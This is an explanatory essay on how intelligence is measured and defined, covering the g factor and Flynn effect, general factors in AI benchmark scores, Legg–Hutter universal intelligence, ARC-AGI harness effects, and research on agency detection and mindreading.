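In 2019, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham analysed existing test data from 31 non-Western countries and found a general factor, g, in nearly all of their samples, so the correlations between test scores are unlikely to be peculiar to people schooled in the West. But factor analysis can only summarise the tests that researchers chose to give. In the Usenge study, children's knowledge of herbal medicines was uncorrelated with their abstract reasoning, so g may leave out abilities that a community considers central to intelligence.

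In the 1980s, the political scientist James Flynn showed that IQ scores had been rising by roughly three points a decade in many industrial countries. Test makers periodically reset the average to 100, so the rise only shows up when people take an old test. At that rate, an average person from a century ago would score about 70 today, which is around the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn thought it absurd to conclude that half of that generation had been disabled.

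Curry reports that the gains were small in vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge but very large in analogies, logic and pattern matching. They came too fast for genetic change to explain. Flynn argued that industrial life caused them by giving people more practice at abstract problems and more reason to care about them. Scores have since started to fall in some European countries.

If people's g had risen, vocabulary should have improved a lot, because vocabulary tests usually have high loadings on g. The small gain in vocabulary therefore suggests that most of the Flynn effect was not a rise in g. But it doesn't show that g is unreal. Correlations between tests depend on how people differ from their own group's average, and that average can move without changing the correlations. If a country doubled its mathematics lessons, all its pupils might become better at mathematics and no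 better at spelling, but the pupils who were best at mathematics would still tend to be good spellers.

### Is g a thing in the head?

In his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused psychologists of *reification*, treating an abstraction as a physical thing. He pointed out that anyone can extract a strong factor from measurements that merely rise together, such as his own age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, the weight of his pet turtle and the distance between galaxies. He also objected that an analyst can describe the same test scores equally well by spreading the variation across several separate abilities, leaving no g.

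Gould's second objection is weaker than it looks, because redescribing the correlations doesn't remove them. The separate abilities usually correlate with one another, so g reappears when those abilities are themselves factor-analyzed. His turtle comparison is also imperfect, because his measurements rise together as time passes, whereas mental tests correlate even among people of the same age who take them in the same week. Those correlations need another explanation. Gould was right, though, that finding a factor doesn't establish that Spearman's mental energy exists, as Thomson's model also shows.

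In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes two meanings of g. *Psychometric g* is the statistical regularity in the scores, and *psychological g* is a single capacity that causes it. Curry accepts only psychometric g. He thinks it is a real pattern in what people can do, but not a component of the mind that causes anything. Similarly, a consumer price index can accurately measure a 5% rise in prices without causing that rise.

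Test scores alone support only the statistical claim, but some researchers still hope to find a psychological g in the speed of mental processing or in a network linking the frontal and parietal regions of the brain. If differences in that network explained most of the correlations between test scores, Curry would be wrong.

In 1974, the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin argued against treating g as a reliable measure of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. They noted that test makers had abandoned tests that didn't correlate well enough with success in life. Lewis Terman, who adapted Binet's test for Americans, disclosed that he dropped tests that correlated poorly with the total "even though they were satisfactory in other respects". Removing items that correlate poorly with the rest raises the correlations among those that remain, so Curry thinks psychologists are wrong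 to treat rising correlations as proof that the tests have become purer measures of general intelligence.

He is right about that, but selection can't explain all the agreement. Spearman and Binet found their correlations in ordinary school subjects, before anyone had an IQ test to refine. Krakauer also cites research in which separately constructed test batteries produced general factors that correlated with each other above 0.95.

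The best argument for the tests is that they predict things people care about: IQ scores correlate with education, income and performance at work. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dropped its admissions test requirement during the COVID-19 pandemic but later restored it, because the scores had significantly improved its predictions of who would do well there. Some of this success is circular, since high scorers will get more degrees in a society that uses tests to award university places. But that doesn't explain why people with higher scores tend to do better than colleagues in the same job.

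It is uncertain how well test scores predict job performance. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between mental ability and job performance at 0.51, after correcting for flaws in the data. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that such corrections had been too large, and estimated it at 0.31. At 0.31, scores account for about a tenth of the variation in performance (0.31² ≈ 0.10). That makes them useful to an employer hiring hundreds of people, but the employer can't tell much from them about any one applicant.

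Good predictions don't require a single cause either. A credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, even though it combines facts as different as missed payments and the age of an account. g is also a limited predictor. In research that Curry cites, it was modestly correlated with creativity and judgement, and uncorrelated with prudence, social intelligence and self-regulation.

### How IQ changed the everyday concept

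Binet's cautious view of his test did not carry over to the United States. Henry Goddard translated the test in 1908 to serve eugenic aims and adopted Spearman's interpretation of what it measured. The army used a version to choose officers in the First World War, and in 1926 the College Board turned the army's test into the SAT for university admissions. By 1946, when Mensa began as a society for people with high IQs, much of the public accepted that IQ and intelligence were the same thing.

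Curry's point that judgements of intelligence shape people also applies to the tests. Once schools and employers rewarded high scores, parents and pupils worked on the skills that produce them. More people then fitted the psychologists' idea of an intelligent person, which made the idea seem more natural. Ian Hacking called this process a *looping effect*, and Curry attributes part of the Flynn effect to it.

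He also thinks that IQ is usually a poor way to talk about someone's mind. In 1926, Terman's colleague Catherine Cox estimated the IQs of historical figures from their biographies. She put Leibniz and John Stuart Mill at 185 or more, and Cervantes and Faraday at only about 105. Even if her estimates were accurate, we would learn very little from them about how Faraday made his discoveries or Cervantes wrote *Don Quixote*.

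Curry probably overstates how far the narrow concept has taken over. The Americans in the 1981 survey had lived with IQ tests all their lives, yet still listed admitting mistakes as a sign of intelligence. He also says a society so devoted to IQ has almost certainly made people dumber in some respects. This may be true, but he gives no measurements showing that earlier generations were more prudent or had better judgement.

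### A general factor across AI models

Researchers can run the same analysis on AI systems by treating each model as a test-taker and each *benchmark*, a standard set of problems, as a test. The early results conflicted. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 LLMs on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one, which the *ADELE technical blog* lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which must be broad enough to cover the relevant abilities.

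Ilić and Gignac analyzed March 2024 results for 591 language models on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than is typical for humans. The researchers had expected to find four narrower factors like those in human test scores, but that statistical model failed, and they chose a different one after seeing the data. They declined to call the factor intelligence because the tests involved no spatial reasoning and the language models might be drawing mainly on learned expertise.

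More recent analyses have also mostly found one dominant factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between those in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks. Between categories, such as mathematics and coding, it was only slightly lower, at 0.68.

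Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the core formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The predicted scores match the real ones well, which is evidence that capability has one dimension. The existence of the index isn't evidence of this, because the formula assumes it.

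The match is not perfect. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the largest component captured about half of the variation in scores, and a second component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on the second component were good at long tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found that both tendencies had continued, although the gap in mathematics had become small for the newest models it covered.

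### Why the factor need not be human g

Gould's turtle comparison fits AI models better than it fits people. Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers several years. Krakauer tested this with 19 models and five benchmarks. The largest component accounted for 90% of the variation before he removed the trend over time and 77% after. So progress over time explains some of the general factor, but apparently not most of it.

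Krakauer also suggests that the factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the largest component's share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 but 64% for those from September 2024 onwards. The earlier group had only eight models and the later one only four, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

Two models released on the same day can still differ in size, training data and the money spent on them. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the remaining correlations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at very different tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so companies pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats Claude's pattern of scores as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic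 concentrated on coding and Claude did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

Human g describes variation among people, a very different population from AI models. People's brains share an evolutionary history, and nobody designs them to do well on published tests. AI companies can choose what to train their models for, and they know many of the benchmarks in advance. Their models are also less independent of each other than people are. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed most of them, largely because many were close variants of one another.

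A factor also leaves out whatever every member of the population has in common. If all models were equally bad at counting coffee mugs, their mug-counting scores would not correlate with anything and would not lower any model's general score. A model can therefore rank first among AI systems on the general factor and still fail at something most adults find easy, as GPT-6.2 Astra does.

AI developers could investigate what causes the general factor in their models' scores more directly than psychologists can investigate human g. They could train two copies of a model identically, except for extra mathematics in one, and see whether that copy also improved at law or at planning a journey. Outsiders can look for an unusual benchmark and check whether it correlates with the others, but they rarely know what a model was trained on. If the extra mathematics improved only mathematics, companies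 could still make models better at everything they trained them to do, but a high general score would be a poor guide to how well a model would do other tasks.

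## Can intelligence be defined without human judgement?

A general factor can only summarise the tests that somebody chose to give. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid that choice by including every task a computer could set. They compared many existing definitions from psychology and AI, and took their common core to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into a formula:

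Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence of an agent π, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will show when two coins land. Always guessing one head wins half the time, while guessing at random wins a third of the time, so the first strategy has the higher V.

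K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 12 bits has a weight of 1/4,096. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Almost everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, although a longer rule fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent that habitually chose the longer rule would do badly in simple environments and would therefore get a lower score.

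The formula ranks some agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only records which action has earned the most reward after each thing it observes. AIXI, a hypothetical agent, gets the maximum score. It considers every computable environment, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) therefore looked for a way to estimate the score.

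People have no special place in the formula, and Legg and Hutter call their measure "in no way anthropocentric". *Anthropocentrism* means treating the human way of doing something as the standard without justifying the choice. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses. If they are right that the measure is not anthropocentric, judges with different values, such as Curry's teacher and uncle, would have to accept the same ranking.

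### Weights and programming languages

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Chess is a one-word program in a language with a built-in command for it, but takes many lines in other languages. The formula therefore requires a *reference machine*, an idealised computer whose language fixes the length of every program. A standard theorem limits how much K can change between two machines to a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between their languages. But a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a thousand.

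Two agents and two environments are enough to show what this can do to a ranking:

| | Score in environment 1 | Score in environment 2 | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Agent B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

A ranks above B whenever the first environment has more than about 45% of the weight. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 correspond to a difference of about 1.2 bits between the lengths of the two shortest programs, so a new language has to shift that difference by only about 2.4 bits to reverse the weights and put B above A.

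Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was a simple one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without such a restriction the effect can be almost total. Their results concern *universal mixtures*, which are weightings that give every environment some positive weight. Each reference machine yields a universal mixture, and each mixture has its own AIXI, the agent that does best under it. Two of the results are:

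- For any AIXI and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture under which that AIXI scores at most ε, while the highest possible score is at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy and any ε > 0, there is a universal mixture under which that policy scores within ε of the highest possible score.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is computable if a program could follow it. Doing nothing is a computable policy, so under some mixture it is almost the most intelligent thing an agent can do. (Leike and Hutter use a slightly larger class of environments than the 2007 formula, and they count later rewards for less.)

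The first result has a short proof. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose a new environment gives no reward after the first action this AIXI takes, but gives the maximum reward forever after any other first action. This environment gets 99% of the weight, and the old mixture keeps the remaining 1%. This AIXI can then score at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99. Cutting every other environment to a hundredth of its old weight is equivalent to making its program about seven bits longer, which is less than one letter takes up in a text file.

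These results show that bad mixtures exist, but not that two sensible reference machines would give different rankings of a person and a chess program, for example. A mixture that gives 99% of the weight to one trap is obviously rigged, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind their main constructions unnatural. The results also don't affect V, because the reward an agent earns in any particular environment is the same under every mixture.

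However, nobody has found a neutral way to say which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010, using the length of the translators that machines need to simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, a notable concession because Hutter invented AIXI.

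So the 2007 formula still requires somebody to choose a programming language, instead of a list of tasks. That is probably an improvement, since a school or an army has much less reason to care which language is chosen. But it doesn't give a single ranking that Curry's teacher and uncle would both have to accept.

### Learning as efficiently as a person

The AI researcher François Chollet deliberately built a human standard into his definition of intelligence. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines it as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how hard the new tasks are. In his view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data or hand-written rules. By this measure, someone who learns a new game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that needs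 a million practice games to play it equally well.

Legg and Hutter had refused to make efficient use of computing resources part of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they pointed out, we wouldn't call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. But an agent that learns quickly does score higher on their formula, since a slow learner misses out on rewards, so they disagree with Chollet less than it seems.

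Comparing learning fairly requires tasks that don't favour whoever already knows more. Chollet restricted his tasks to *Core Knowledge*, the basic understanding that some developmental psychologists think humans are born with or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explicitly uses humans as the standard, defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

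The original test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds on average. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, requires several steps of reasoning and takes people about five minutes. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the goal or what the controls do. Its designers banned letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go".

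These bans avoid the problem with using English vocabulary in Usenge, but they don't make the games free of culture, because pattern matching was among the skills that improved most in the Flynn effect.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a baseline from people playing for the first time. Only moves in the game count, so the agent can think for as long as it likes between them. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets only 25% of the credit for a level. This is because the rule squares the ratio of human actions to agent actions, and (1/2)² = 0.25.

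Squaring is a convention, and it can change which agent wins. Suppose one agent finishes every game but always takes twice as many actions as people do, while another matches people in 40% of the games and finishes none of the others. Under the official rule, the first scores 25% and the second 40%. Without the squaring, the first would score 50% and win.

The choice of games matters even more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation writes new versions as AI systems catch up. Like the failures with coffee mugs, a low score therefore reveals a weakness but doesn't show how well a system does in general. A test that asked people to multiply 20-digit numbers in their heads would have the opposite bias.

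### Scores on ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, although people could solve every game. Scores then rose quickly, but they depend on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the Provider Adapter harness also preserves its reasoning.

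| Model | Harness | Reasoning effort | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | not given | 7.8% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | maximum | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | high | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | none | 96.7% | not given |

According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the earlier OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two scores come from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize, which is still a very large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the same harness.

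The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same interface. But a harness that preserves a model's reasoning may be fairer for comparing models with people, because a person playing one of these games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago.

Other scores under the same name come from different games and rules. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for the organisers' own evaluations, and 55 private ones for competitions. Competition entries must run offline on a single graphics processor within nine hours. Researchers who test commercial models on the public games face no such limits, and nobody verifies their results in a standard way. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the benchmark doesn't specify how a harness should organise memory, tools or planning.

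Astra's 99.9% score shows that, with that harness, it needed about as few moves as people did in those games. This doesn't establish that Astra learns as efficiently as a person, because Chollet's definition also takes prior practice into account, and the score doesn't account for anything a model learned in training.

The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that training on huge numbers of similar puzzles helped leading models with both earlier versions of the ARC test. While solving one ARC puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated the numbers in the grid into ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The foundation infers that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. The games in the new version are harder to prepare for because the designers try to make each one unlike the others and unlike existing video games. Still, outsiders can't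 tell how much a company has trained its model on similar games.

### A definition taken from human tests

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a broader human standard in the paper *A Definition of AGI*. By their definition, an AI counts as AGI if it is at least as versatile and as skilled at mental tasks as an adult with a good education. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from decades of factor analysis of human test scores. The list has ten abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, and each counts for 10% of the total score.

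This definition covers far more than puzzle games, and it shows both where a system falls short and by how much. But the equal weights are hard to defend. A system that could store no new memories could still score 90%, even though a person with that disability would struggle to hold most jobs.

The list may also omit abilities that nearly all adults share but an AI system lacks, because factor analysis leaves out whatever a whole population has in common. Ilić and Gignac looked for human-like factors in machines and did not find them, which suggests that abilities need not group together in machines as they do in people.

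### The case against a single scale

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that no choice of weights will fix this. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide them into types or to weight each type. Anyone who wants a single number still has to do both. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

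Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes complex processing, and AI researchers have spent decades on it. A scale of intelligence that leaves out vision omits a large part of what human minds do, but anyone who includes it has to decide how much it should count compared with solving verbal puzzles. Human abilities don't settle this, because they cover only some of what a mind could do. We can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and a spelling test would be unfair to a dolphin.

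Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that the weights are partly arbitrary, but the choice of weights doesn't always affect the ranking. An agent C with scores of 0.95 and 0.75 would beat both A and B from the earlier table under any weights, because it is better in both environments. A ranking can also hold despite a few exceptions. If one system beats another by 0.3 on each of nine tasks and loses by 0.6 on a tenth, it stays ahead as long as the tenth task gets less than a third of the weight.

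Leike and Hutter proved a theorem that limits this reply. Every policy is *Pareto optimal* across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. If a rival beats an agent in one environment, there is always another environment that treats the two identically until they choose differently, then rewards the agent forever and gives the rival nothing. So C is better than A at everything only if the table leaves out such environments. Leaving them out is a human judgement, but it is easy to defend, since nobody needs a system that does well only where the environment is set up to reward whatever it happens to do.

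Correlations between abilities also help, because if models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, most reasonable weightings will rank them in roughly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Howard Gardner's view that different human skills correlate poorly. The positive manifold, the finding that people's scores on different cognitive tests tend to correlate positively, counts against him, and the correlations among language models are stronger still. A single number can therefore be quite informative for comparing language models with each other, but it is less informative for comparing a language model with a person, because correlations within each group don't establish how to weigh one group's strengths against the other's.

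Some comparisons of intelligence are therefore firmer than others. Today's best language models are more capable than those of 2019 on any reasonable weighting of abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess programs are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". But the best language models are much better than most people at mathematics and worse than most at some very easy questions, so any overall comparison with people depends on how much weight each ability gets.

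The choice of tasks and their weights is a matter of convention, though some conventions suit a purpose much better than others. A hospital that wants help with diagnosis should give more weight to diagnosis than to grid puzzles, whatever weights a general index uses. Once the tasks are chosen, how well a system performs on them doesn't depend on convention. If ARC Prize stopped squaring its penalty, many scores would rise, but the number of moves each model made would be the same.

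## Where do intuitions about minds come from?

People usually decide whether something has a mind by watching what it does, and very little behaviour is enough. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a short film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap like a door. They asked the students only to write down what happened. All but one described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fight over a woman. The one student who described geometric shapes still called the large triangle "he" near the end.

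Heider and Simmel then told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what they were like. The shapes were pieces of cardboard that somebody had moved slightly between film exposures. Thirty-five students called the large triangle aggressive or something similar. Thirteen described the small triangle with words such as "clever" or "crafty". Most students thought it had locked the large triangle in the house, and three called the large triangle stupid for being fooled.

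The film is often cited as proof that people see agents, things that act on goals, where there are none. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, object that Heider and Simmel deliberately made the shapes move like agents, and that no viewer believed a triangle was in love. In later research, removing some of the agent-like cues stopped people from seeing agents. So the film is better evidence that movement without a face or a voice can make people think of goals and character.

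Babies seem to do something similar. In 1995, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-olds a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large one. They then removed the barrier. Sometimes the small circle went straight across, and sometimes it jumped as before. Babies tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and these babies looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Other babies, who had first watched the circle jump when the barrier wasn't in its way, showed no such preference. A 1999 study found the effect at nine months but not at six.

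The babies apparently expected the circle to take the shortest route. Gergely and Csibra think this requires understanding goals and obstacles, but not that the circle has beliefs. The result doesn't show that the expectation is innate, because a nine-month-old has already spent a lot of time watching people walk around furniture.

A third kind of evidence comes from brain damage. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes patients who can no longer recognise animals but still recognise other things, and patients with the opposite problem. Without the second group, the first might be explained by animals simply being harder to recognise. The supplement concludes that separate brain areas handle animals and non-animals because the difference mattered so much to our ancestors.

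That conclusion is plausible but disputed. In 1984, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice suggested that we know animals mainly by how they look and tools mainly by what they are for. Damage to visual knowledge would then affect animals most, even if no part of the brain specialised in them. This would explain why many of these patients also struggle with fruit and vegetables. In 1998, Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton responded by describing a patient who had trouble only with animals, and whose knowledge of what animals do was as poor as her knowledge of how they look. Either way, recognising a picture of a horse is a very different task from judging what the horse is thinking.

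### The cost of a false alarm

The usual evolutionary explanation for seeing agents so readily is that missing one could be fatal. Haselton and Nettle (2006) argue more generally in *The Paranoid Optimist* that if one kind of error consistently did more harm than another over evolutionary history, selection should have favoured a bias towards the less harmful error.

Suppose someone hears a rustle in the grass, and the probability that a leopard caused it is p. Running from nothing costs C_false, and ignoring a leopard costs C_miss. The expected cost of running is (1 − p) × C_false, while the expected cost of staying is p × C_miss. Running is therefore the better choice when

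p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If running from nothing does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a leopard does 99, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1%. If both mistakes were equally harmful, that threshold would be 50%. Most of the drop comes early. The threshold is 25% when a miss is three times as harmful as a false alarm, and 10% when it is nine times as harmful.

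McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that none of this requires a false belief. Suppose someone knows that leopards cause exactly two of every hundred rustles, and suppose missing a leopard is 99 times as harmful as running needlessly. If she always runs, her 98 false alarms do 98 units of harm. If she never runs, the two leopards do 2 × 99 = 198. She should therefore run every time, even though she correctly thinks each rustle is almost certainly not a leopard. Her behaviour is equally consistent with knowing the exact odds and with overestimating them, so an observer who saw her run from the wind 98 times might wrongly conclude that she overestimates them.

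The danger of missing predators can explain why people are jumpy, but not why they would overestimate how many agents there are. McKay and Efferson think selection might still have favoured such an overestimate if accurate beliefs were unavailable, for example because forming them required too much brain tissue. The additional assumption that accurate beliefs were unavailable needs its own evidence.

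*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, by Efferson, McKay and Fehr, reports an experiment with 670 people in Zurich designed to separate the two effects. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue after getting a hint that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, a mistake cost twice as much when the state was red. In some, the instructions also described the results under red as rewards and punishments from somebody ("We will punish you") instead of as rises and falls in income. This wording was meant to make people think of an unseen agent, but it had no detectable effect. Unequal costs did influence people's guesses, as the formula predicts. Because a phrase on a screen is much less alarming than a rustle in the dark, the experiment is only weak evidence against a biased belief.

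### Is there an agency detector?

Some researchers who study religion have proposed that the brain has a specialised system for detecting agents, and that it goes off too easily. The psychologist Justin Barrett called it the *hyperactive agency detection device* and suggested that its false alarms encourage people to believe in ghosts and gods. Szymanek et al. (2024) describe the experimental evidence for such a device as inconclusive.

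If people have a hypersensitive agency detection device, they should perceive more agents that aren't there when they are frightened. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) tested this in six experiments with 233 participants. The researchers used threatening pictures, horror music and a dark basement in virtual reality to frighten people. Participants then looked for a walking figure among moving dots, listened for a voice in noise, or judged whether shapes were moving intentionally. The threats did not increase false alarms, and in five of the six experiments, people leaned towards saying that no agent was present.

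The participants knew they were safe, and the threats were mild to moderate. Maij and colleagues also chose their sample sizes to detect a fairly large effect, so they could have missed a small one. They cite an earlier study in which people were more likely to mistake a rope for a snake while listening to frightening music. Willard and Russell-Wilks therefore overstate slightly when they say that almost 30 years of research have produced no supporting evidence, but the theory has little support for one so popular.

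Van Leeuwen and van Elk (2018), in *Seeking the supernatural*, accept that people detect agents quickly and make many false alarms. In some experiments, people reported faces in 30 to 40% of images that contained only random noise. But they reject the idea that a single device detects agents. Different parts of the brain respond to faces, bodies, voices and movement, and some of these parts may have other functions too. For instance, an area that responds strongly to faces also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers.

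They also distinguish an intuition from a belief. You may flinch when someone throws you a rubber snake, even if you know it's rubber. Believing that a particular god visited you takes much more than a flinch, and most of what it takes comes from other people. Religious upbringing predicts whether someone is religious far better than any measure of agency detection.

Andersen (2019), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, offers another explanation for the false alarms. On his account, the brain constantly combines expectations with sensory input, and it relies more on expectations when the senses are unreliable. Suppose a walker in a forest sees a dim shape that is 1.5 times as likely to appear when a person is there as when there is only a bush. The shape would raise the walker's estimate of the chance that someone is there from 1% to about 1.5%, or from 40% to 50% if the walker already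 thought meeting someone was that likely. The walker doesn't need a special detector in either case, and the initial estimate can depend heavily on local stories about the forest.

Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019) tested the idea in *Agency detection in predictive minds. A virtual reality study* by having people look for beings in a virtual forest. Those who had been led to expect many beings reported far more that weren't there. This supports a large role for expectation, though it doesn't rule out a specialised system. Sasaki and Cohen (2019) reply to Andersen in *Explaining agency detection within a domain-specific, culturally attuned model* that a system can specialise in detecting agents and still adjust to the surrounding culture.

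Willard and Russell-Wilks trace these intuitions to slow, effortful reasoning rather than perception. They think people attribute minds to droughts and misfortunes when they badly want an explanation and have no simpler one. This fits Turing's remark that we feel little temptation to call something intelligent once we can explain and predict what it does. But their account can't explain every case, because the students who watched the triangles were not trying to solve a mystery. People probably attribute minds in both ways, quickly when they see movement and more slowly when other explanations fail.

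### Learning to read minds

Folk psychology involves more than recognizing that something has a goal. It also includes *mindreading*, psychologists' term for working out what others think, want and feel. In the standard test, children hear a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. They then say where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Most three-year-olds in Europe and North America say the box, where the marble is, while most five-year-olds say the basket, where Sally thinks it is.

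Many psychologists think that children pass this test when an inherited ability matures. Cecilia Heyes argues that they learn mindreading from other people, much as they learn to read print. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so no one thinks that natural selection gave humans genes for reading it. Yet literate adults read quickly and automatically, and brain damage can destroy their ability to read while leaving other skills intact. So an ability isn't necessarily innate just because it is fast, automatic and dependent on a dedicated brain area. This also undermines much of the evidence for an inherited agency detector.

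Heyes also has more direct evidence. Children whose mothers talk more about thoughts and feelings tend to do better on such tests later. In Samoa, where many people consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking, one study found that most children didn't pass until they were about eight. Deaf people in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language in the late 1970s. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that its first users, by then adults, had few signs for mental states and did poorly on a false-belief test. Two years later, after spending time with younger signers, they had more of these signs and did better on the test.

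The Nicaraguan study involved fewer than 20 people, but its result is hard to reconcile with the view that mindreading simply matures, since the first signers had been adults for years. The Samoan result is easier to reconcile with that view, because a child who has learned not to discuss other people's thoughts may understand where Sally will look but be reluctant to say so.

The main reply to Heyes comes from studies that don't require participants to speak. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman reached for a toy in its real location, although she had last seen it somewhere else. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues reported that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked towards the place where a person with a false belief was about to search. Nobody had taught the apes to talk about beliefs. Heyes replies that simpler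 processes, such as attention to unfamiliar combinations of objects and movements, could produce the same looking patterns. Several laboratories have also failed to reproduce some of the infant results.

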